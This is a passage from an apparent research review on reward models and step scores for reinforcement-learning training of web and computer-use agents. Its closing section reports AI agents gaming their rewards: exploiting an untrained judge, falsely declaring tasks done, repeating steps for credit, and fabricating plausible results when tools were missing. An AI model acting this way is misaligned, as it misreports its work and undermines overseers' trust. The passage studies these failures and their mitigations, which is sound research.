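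When Yang and colleagues used an untrained judge, a general Qwen model also with 8 billion parameters, the agent's training reward rose higher but its success rate was substantially lower. The agent therefore seems to have been able to game the untrained judge, and training the judge on 12,500 labelled attempts seems to have made its reward usable. This is the best direct evidence that training a reward model can beat prompting a small one. The labels were another AI model's verdicts on whether each attempt succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether preference pairs would work as well.

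The kind of attempts a reward model learns from may matter as much as their number. The 8B judge learned from attempts by agents in training, which were similar to the ones it later scored. WebArbiter and SurfPRM learned from human demonstrations and artificial mistakes, and their training data included no attempts by an agent trying to earn a high reward.

The benchmarks add some uncertainty. Researchers can rarely check a live website's database, so the test scores presumably come from model judges too. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 failures and attributed 9% to unclear tasks or to the judge, and 51% to blocked pages and other technical problems, which no reward model could fix.

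### Adding scores for each step

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* tests whether step scores help when the final reward is already good. OSWorld's scripts check the finished task, and a prompted Qwen model with 27 billion parameters rates the steps. It first splits the attempt into stages, such as opening the settings and finding the privacy page. It then rates each action and each stage on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the ratings as

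step score = action rating × (0.1 + 0.9 × stage rating)

An action scores highly only if it was useful and its stage helped with the task. Suppose the chair agent is looking for a black chair but ticks "white". Even though the click worked, an accurate critic would rate both the action and its stage as harmful, so the step would score 0.

The agent completed 22.6% of the 140 tasks before training, 30.4% after training on the final check alone, and 34.5% after training with the step scores added. Each figure is an average of three evaluations, with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points for the trained agents. The three evaluations used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

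The evidence of transfer is even weaker. On the 65 tasks outside the training set, success rose from 6.2% to 9.2%, equivalent to two more tasks solved (six instead of four). These tasks were unusually hard, because the training set consisted of tasks that the untrained agent could solve at least once in 32 attempts. They also came from the same three programs as the training tasks, and each program had its own training run, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a new program or website.

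Training on inaccurate step scores may produce a worse agent than training without step scores. On 47 tasks in a presentation program, training on the final check alone gave a success rate of 41.6%. Adding scores from a critic that viewed the attempt in fixed blocks of five screenshots gave 38.1%, while adding scores from a critic that split the attempt into stages gave 43.3%. On human-labelled steps, the first critic had an accuracy of 73.4% and the second 81.2%. These results fit the idea that better step scores train better agents, but the differences in success amount to only one or two tasks.

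Of the 65 errors the researchers examined, 27 came from the critic's lack of knowledge of the software. For example, it looked for cookie settings in the password manager. A critic would probably make more of these errors on unfamiliar websites. Another 15 came from misreading the screen. In one case, the critic treated an email dated 3/1/2024 as newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave full marks for opening it.

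### How agents gamed the reward

GRPO's formula helps explain why the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiment took hold only on hard problems. Suppose an agent fails all eight attempts at a hard problem. If the judge rejects them all, the rewards are equal and Yang and colleagues' method discards the group. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. In a group where the judge accepts four attempts, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of only 1.

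The clearest case of an agent gaming its reward on live websites occurred with the untrained 8B judge, although Yang and colleagues don't describe in their main account what the agent learned to do. Replacing the judge with the trained version fixed the problem, and reward and success rose together.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reused each batch of attempts for three rounds of updates. The training reward stayed high, but success peaked early and then fell. Two rounds worked best. The researchers suggest that the older attempts no longer matched the agent's current behaviour, which can lead to over-optimisation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from errors in the judge and how much from instability caused by the old data. Their main runs also had no KL penalty.

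An agent that decides when to stop may claim success too soon. In one attempt to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting, the agent never found the setting but declared the task done. The critic in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* gave some credit for opening the right menus and a score of 0 for the declaration. The paper doesn't measure how much this scoring reduced false claims. Hu and colleagues' ZeroGUI system is stricter and accepts an attempt only if several judge votes are unanimous, though the votes can still all be wrong in the same way.

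Agents can also earn undeserved credit by repeating steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains agents that work through a command line, gives the example of a rule that rewards repeated attempts to fix a fault. An agent can satisfy a model judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The paper therefore adds programs that detect repetition and empty commands. These programs give each step either 0 or −1, so the agent can't gain points from them. The paper says this largely prevents the common tricks, but its description of the method doesn't include a measured effect.

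Guo and colleagues' step rules also only penalise. They subtract 0.001 for a step that fails, leaves the screen unchanged, or changes the screen without making progress. Clicking a working element is never penalised, so the chair agent could tick and untick "black" forever without penalty under these rules. The judge's separate efficiency score would have to discourage this. Rules that only penalise can also favour stopping early, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalties. With a penalty this small, the effect is probably minor as long as the judge reliably rejects unfinished work.

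Faulty tasks can lead an agent to game its reward. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an agent for office work, found that some generated tasks needed image tools the agent couldn't use, and that the agent earned reward by making up plausible results. The developers isolated the agent's workspace, restricted its tools and audited its actions. In their latest audit of 4,352 attempts, they confirmed four cases of gaming, all on the same task. The audit doesn't count ordinary errors, so it doesn't measure how often failed attempts were scored as successes. The same fault could easily arise with generated web tasks, for example if a task asks for a filter that the shop doesn't have.
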